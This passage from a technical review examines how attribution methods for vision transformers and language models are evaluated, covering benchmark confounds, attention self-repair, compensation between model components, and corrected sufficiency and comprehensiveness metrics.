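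VarGrad had the highest average max-sensitivity in the benchmark, 73.5 on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that noise pushes information across the hard boundaries between Swin's windows. But this cannot fully explain the result, because VarGrad also averaged 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows. They report medians only for the two class activation methods, so a few images may account for VarGrad's high averages too.

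The benchmark also includes the faithfulness correlation, computed on random sets of pixels. The averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). *HiLRP* argues that modern transformers are so robust to masking that the output hardly changes, but ResNet-50's averages were just as close to zero. The settings offer a simpler explanation. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than 0.5%, and each correlation used only 20 sets. When two quantities are unrelated, correlations computed from 20 measurements have a standard deviation of 0.23, and the scores for individual images varied about as much, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values of all attributions, which discards whether a pixel raises or lowers the output. These settings cannot separate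 the methods, so the result does not show that the methods are equally faithful.

### Confounded differences between the networks

The eight networks differ in both architecture and size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the two, and draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures. Training may also matter. *HiLRP* compares six versions of one transformer architecture with different pretraining, and reports that the pretraining objective determined what the explanations marked.

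The sampling is also weak, since the results come from one random seed and max-sensitivity used only three perturbations per image. The number of images is uncertain too. For PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT and the two EfficientViT networks, 53 of the 55 pointing scores are even hundredths. A sample of 50 images can produce only even hundredths, whereas with 1,000 images about half the rounded scores should be odd hundredths. *HiLRP* reports most of the same scores but gives 100 images as the sample for its full comparison. With 50 to 100 images, a score of 0.55 has a margin of error of 0.10 to 0.14, so Grad-CAM is clearly worse on EfficientViT-B2 than on ResNet-50, but not clearly worse than a random point.

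The two papers also differ in how they say the images were prepared. The August benchmark scaled pixel values the same way for every network, while *HiLRP* used each network's own scaling and warns that the wrong scaling severely reduces accuracy and invalidates the attributions. Since so many scores are identical, at least one description is probably inaccurate.

The implementation can matter as much as the architecture. Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the rerun, which used different software. Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM in both runs.

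### Reordered methods and constant disagreement

The strong effect of architecture in this benchmark is compatible with LATEC's finding that architecture hardly affects how much metrics disagree. LATEC's analysis measured the gap between metrics on a given network, while the correlation of 0.35 measures how one metric's ranking changes between networks. Suppose two metrics rank a method first and fifth on one network, and 11th and 15th on another. The metrics are four places apart on both networks, but each ranks the method ten places lower on the second.

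LATEC was also unlikely to detect the failure on linear attention. Its image networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, and DeiT, a transformer with global attention. Its final rankings combine the results from all three, so a method that failed on only one could still get a good average rank. Adding metrics would not solve this problem, because the evaluator has to test the architecture in question. In the August benchmark, the pointing scores on ResNet-50 predict well how nine of the methods compare on EfficientViT-B2, but Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 and came last on EfficientViT-B2.

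## How the assumptions fare in language models

Language models use the same kind of attention layer as ViT-B/16. Because the softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose, to simplify, that each token's value vector is a single number and that the output F is the weighted average of these numbers. Adding a token with value v and weight α then changes the output by

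F_new − F_old = α(v − F_old).

A word's effect depends on the rest of the text. If "decent" has a value of 1, it raises the model's output for a review that averages 0 and lowers it for one that averages 2. Its effect also changes within a single review as an evaluator deletes other words, because each deletion changes the average.

### Transformers and additive models

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove this observation formally in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. An additive model of a text has the form b + Σᵢ wᵢ(tᵢ), where b is a constant and wᵢ(tᵢ) is a score that depends only on the token tᵢ and its position i. The theorem covers transformers that have a maximum length of at least two tokens and no positional embeddings, the signals that encode each token's position. No choice of weights makes such a transformer equal to an additive model on every text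 up to its maximum length, unless the model is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof compares texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Every copy has the same value vector, so their weighted average is also that vector, whatever the weights. The later layers receive the same input for both texts and produce the same output, whereas an additive model would add the score of the second "perfect". In a deeper network, all positions hold identical vectors after the first layer, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

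Real language models do have positional embeddings, so they could in principle tell the two texts apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that to do so, the later layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which they consider infeasible for networks of reasonable size.

The theorem also assumes that removing words shortens the text. If an evaluator instead replaces the words with a mask token, the length n stays fixed, and a layer that gives every token the weight 1/n outputs (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ, which is additive. The theorem therefore does not rule out additive behaviour under this kind of removal. It also does not give the size of the error for a particular text.

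Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller relative of BERT, all with positional embeddings, on artificial texts of about 15 words drawn from a vocabulary of ten. The log-odds of each text's label were the sum of its words' scores. When a text contained only the word "perfect", the output of ordinary fully connected networks rose with the number of repetitions, roughly as it should have. The transformers' output stayed almost constant, however many layers they had. Such texts were very rare in training, so this was a test of extrapolation, but the fully connected networks faced the same difficulty.

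SHAP then scored each "perfect" above its true value of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. Leemann and colleagues present this as a failure of the explanation. SHAP did fail to recover the rule behind the data, but the transformers had not learned that rule. If the network's output stays constant as copies of the word are added, scores that shrink with the number of copies describe the network correctly.

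### Two scores for each token

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, a formula with two scores per token. The value v is the output that the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines its weight against other tokens:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

A transformer can represent any formula of this kind. In principle, 2m − 1 model calls are enough to recover the scores of m different tokens, but that calculation is numerically unstable, so the software fits the scores to a larger sample of texts. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

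To test SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, relevance propagation. Some of this gain may arise because this version of SLALOM was fitted to similar random removals, while relevance propagation uses none. The advantage mostly disappears when only the ranking of words counts. On a test that inserts the top-ranked words first, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032, where lower is better, and relevance propagation averaged 0.041. SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 11.6 for SHAP.

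SLALOM covers only one kind of interaction between words. It scores a text as a weighted average of its words' values, and a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values. If "never" and "fails" are both unfavourable alone, SLALOM therefore cannot score "never fails" as favourable. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not capture the meaning of phrases.

### When one token makes up for another

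Attention can hide a token's influence. In a small example, two tokens each have an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, and a third has a score of 0 and a value of 0. Since e² is about 7.39, the softmax gives the weights 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the output is 0.937. The table shows what happens when an evaluator removes one or both of the first two tokens.

| Intervention | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
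| Mask one, so that the softmax shares its weight among the rest | 0.881 | 0.056 |
| Replace one with a neutral token (score 0, value 0) | 0.787 | 0.150 |
| Set one value to 0 but keep the original attention weights | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Mask both | 0 | 0.937 |

Each token of the pair receives 47% of the attention, but masking only one lowers the output by just 6%, because most of its attention weight shifts to the other. The interaction is 0.937 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0 = −0.825, which indicates strong redundancy. The first three rows show that the measured effect of the same token can vary eightfold depending on how the evaluator removes it.

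Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair and prove that it also shrinks gradients. Let aⱼ be the attention score of token j, sⱼ its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ the rate at which the output z changes with that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, their g values are equal and the differences between them are zero. Only tokens with very little weight then contribute to the sum. In the example, the gradient for one of the pair is 0.468 × 0.063 × (1 − 0) = 0.030.

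Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took the most influential 1% of attention weights and counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the g values of all such tokens were nearly equal. They found cases in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds. In the cases they found, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

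### Compensation between components

Researchers had already seen compensation when they removed whole components of a language model instead of input words. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer and found that another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have explained the compensation. In GPT-2 Small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation, or "self-repair", on a task about names to two attention heads (parallel attention mechanisms within a layer) that normally make the predicted name less likely.

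Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text, meaning how much later components compensate when an attention head is removed. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in several families of models, using a million tokens of text for some models. Later components partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the removal.

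They traced possibly 30% of the repair to layer normalisation, which divides a model's internal vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to S′ and everything else grows. The score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component has responded to it.

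Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, because the components that seem to step in were already opposing the removed one. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then reduced the signal in these neurons step by step. Let λ be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line,

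E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

and a negative γ_r means that the component works against the signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not necessarily contradict the 30% of Rushing and Nanda, who studied direct effects of attention heads on ordinary text.

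A linear network would produce this kind of straight line. Suppose one component adds c to the output and a later one subtracts 0.4 times that amount. Removing the first lowers the output by only 0.6c, and someone who expected a drop of c might conclude that the second component had compensated for the loss. An attribution to the inputs would still be correct, because the net effect is 0.6c. This kind of compensation can therefore mislead researchers who study components, but unlike the redundancy created by the softmax, it does not violate the linearity assumption for inputs.

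### Attribution methods that allow for compensation

Edin and colleagues change how software computes gradients so that the scores reflect what happens when several interacting parts change together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), has three corrections:

- It flattens the softmax during the gradient calculation, so that more tokens have substantial weight and the differences in g cancel less.
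- It treats the normalising factor S as a constant.
- It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If x = 3 feeds both 4x and 5x, their product is 180, but input times gradient gives 360.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six datasets. On fact-checking with Llama-3.1 8B, GIM had a comprehensiveness of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.50 for integrated gradients. But on the same task with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, GIM scored lower than AttnLRP, 0.51 to 0.61. They also removed one correction at a time, and the table gives the results for yes-or-no questions about a passage.

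| Version | Llama-3.2 1B, comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Gemma-2 2B, comprehensiveness / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.03 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.07 |
| Without the constant factor S | 0.36 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Without halving | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.53 |

The softmax correction usually matters least, although it is the one designed for attention self-repair. This may be because it raises the gradient too little. In the three-token example, flattening the softmax as GIM does changes the attention weights to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. This raises the gradient for one of the two equally weighted tokens from 0.030 to at most 0.066, still far below that token's 47% share of the attention.

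In an analogy that Edin and colleagues take from Judea Pearl, two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier would not save the prisoner, but it would be odd to conclude that neither was responsible. Edin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the joint effect is not always the right quantity. If the question is what happens when an editor deletes one word, the small individual effect is the correct answer.

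### How much text a test leaves in place

A classifier's explanation can cover a single output, whereas a text generator produces many tokens. Each token depends on the prompt and on everything generated so far, so most methods compute a separate attribution for each generated token. Removing part of the input can change all the text that follows, so evaluators often compare next-token probabilities instead of whole answers.

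Two popular metrics for generators, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that remove words at random. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the representations of the other words to zero. A good explanation should keep the next-token probabilities close to their original values. Soft-NC instead removes each word with a probability equal to its score, and gives the explanation a higher score when the next-token probabilities change more.

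Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can improve its Soft-NS result just by giving higher scores, because more of the text is then kept. Their results for Llama-3.1 8B on film reviews include random scores and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's value vector to zero.

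| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores ranked second among the eight methods compared, and Value Zeroing ranked last. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed share π of the text. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives the same words the squares of these scores. The first keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.2, although they rank the words identically. After the correction, both methods have the same scores for any π. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

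With the correction, random scores ranked last for sufficiency on the film reviews with both models. Value Zeroing ranked first with one model and second with the other. This is strong evidence that much of the original ranking was due to the amount of retained text.

The corrected comprehensiveness metric still has problems. On single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first of nine methods with one model and second with the other. The correction also does not address the unfamiliar inputs produced by setting word representations to zero. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan had also chosen how many layers Grad-ELLM used for each model and dataset based on its results on these same metrics.

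Other recent results need rechecking with the amount of text held constant. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add second derivatives to the attribution in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, because gradients can miss the effects of saturation. They report that HETA is more faithful than existing methods, but measured this with the uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Their second test joins an irrelevant story to a passage that answers a question, and subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the evidence. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. The paper defines the attribution scores as non-negative and summing to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, and the published numbers must use some other scale.

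### Answers from memory and explanations in words

A language model may also have learned an answer in training, and so keep it after an evaluator deletes the evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises this among other objections to removal tests. It is a position paper about self-explanations, the reasons that language models give in words for their own outputs. The paper argues that these explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful, and that the usual tests cannot determine whether they are faithful because Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions do not hold for language models.

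Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against the model assumption by pointing out that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. This is a good reason not to rely on a single run, but an evaluator can account for the variation by comparing the answers' probabilities or repeating the test many times. They also cite models with comparable accuracy but different explanations. Such models may disagree on many individual inputs, so they do not necessarily meet the assumption's condition of making the same predictions.

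One objection to the prediction assumption is that removing a comma can change a model's output, but this does not show that the assumption is false. The assumption implies similar reasoning only when the outputs are also similar, so if the output changes, the explanation should also change under the assumption. Sensitivity to prompts does leave evaluators with fewer usable pairs of inputs. The film-review model that kept its decision while selecting entirely different words is a much better counterexample.

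Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the point about memory to the linearity assumption. They cite models that still predict a sentiment after all the emotional words are removed, and models that answer questions without the necessary information. But a model that ignores its input is additive, because every word has a score of zero. If an explanation attributes this model's prediction to a word in the input, the removal test correctly rejects the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged prediction can be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

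The objection is stronger if the model uses the text when it is present and relies on memory when it is not. The text and the memory are then redundant, like "superb" and "brilliant", except that the evaluator cannot delete the memory. A truthful explanation that cites the text would fail the test. An evaluator could check for this by changing the evidence instead of deleting it, for example by altering a date in a passage. If the answer changes to match the new date, the model used the passage. This check isn't conclusive either, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit and that unnatural text may lead it to refuse to answer.

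They recommend paying more attention to whether self-explanations help people make decisions. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to test whether an explanation is faithful.

### Training models to accept missing words

Another response is to change the model so that removal becomes a fair test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do this while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They leave half the examples in each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others. The model therefore learns to classify texts with any number of words missing. Unlike ROAR, this approach needs no retraining for each explanation, and the evaluator tests the same model that people will use.

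Madsen and colleagues also check that the masked texts are no longer unfamiliar to the model. They record the distribution of the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then test statistically whether texts masked according to an explanation fit that distribution. They note that this test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

One test of faithfulness masks the top-ranked tokens, for example 10% of the text, recomputes the attribution on what remains, and repeats until every token is masked. The attribution is recomputed because a redundant word may become important only after the word it duplicates is masked. An attribution counts as faithful if masking its top-ranked tokens lowers accuracy more than masking random tokens does. Across 16 datasets and nine attribution methods, methods that themselves mask words were generally more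 faithful than gradient-based ones. Masked fine-tuning made the masking methods consistently more faithful and also improved some gradient-based methods. The advantage of masking methods is partly built in, as Ju and colleagues found with BERT, because the test also masks words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to training from scratch. Its model, Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens throughout training, so it learns to treat the mask as missing information. On benchmarks it scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The paper uses the mask as the baseline for integrated gradients. Training covers only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, because each token in the training data is either masked or intact, although the paper describes the whole path as made up of states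 the model was trained on. Deleting whole tokens is therefore a fairer test of this model than the paper's own attribution method.

Training on damaged text also changes how a model responds to removal. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied why language models often answer correctly after words are deleted, replaced or misspelled. They compared the actual change in the output with the change a linear approximation predicts from the model's internal state. The approximation's error was about eight times larger when the model failed than when it still answered correctly. Some of this gap is unsurprising because failures usually involve larger changes in output, but the gap also widened as the change to the internal state grew, as expected from curvature.

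They then fine-tuned a small transformer on number sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. Its accuracy had fallen to 50% when 40% of the sequence was corrupted, but after fine-tuning it fell that far only when 90% was corrupted. Its response to corruption also became more nearly linear, which is encouraging for the linearity assumption. However, if a model can reconstruct an answer from a tenth of its input, its output will change little when an evaluator removes any single part. Training on masked text makes inputs with missing words more like the model's training data, but it may also make the remaining words better substitutes for the missing ones.
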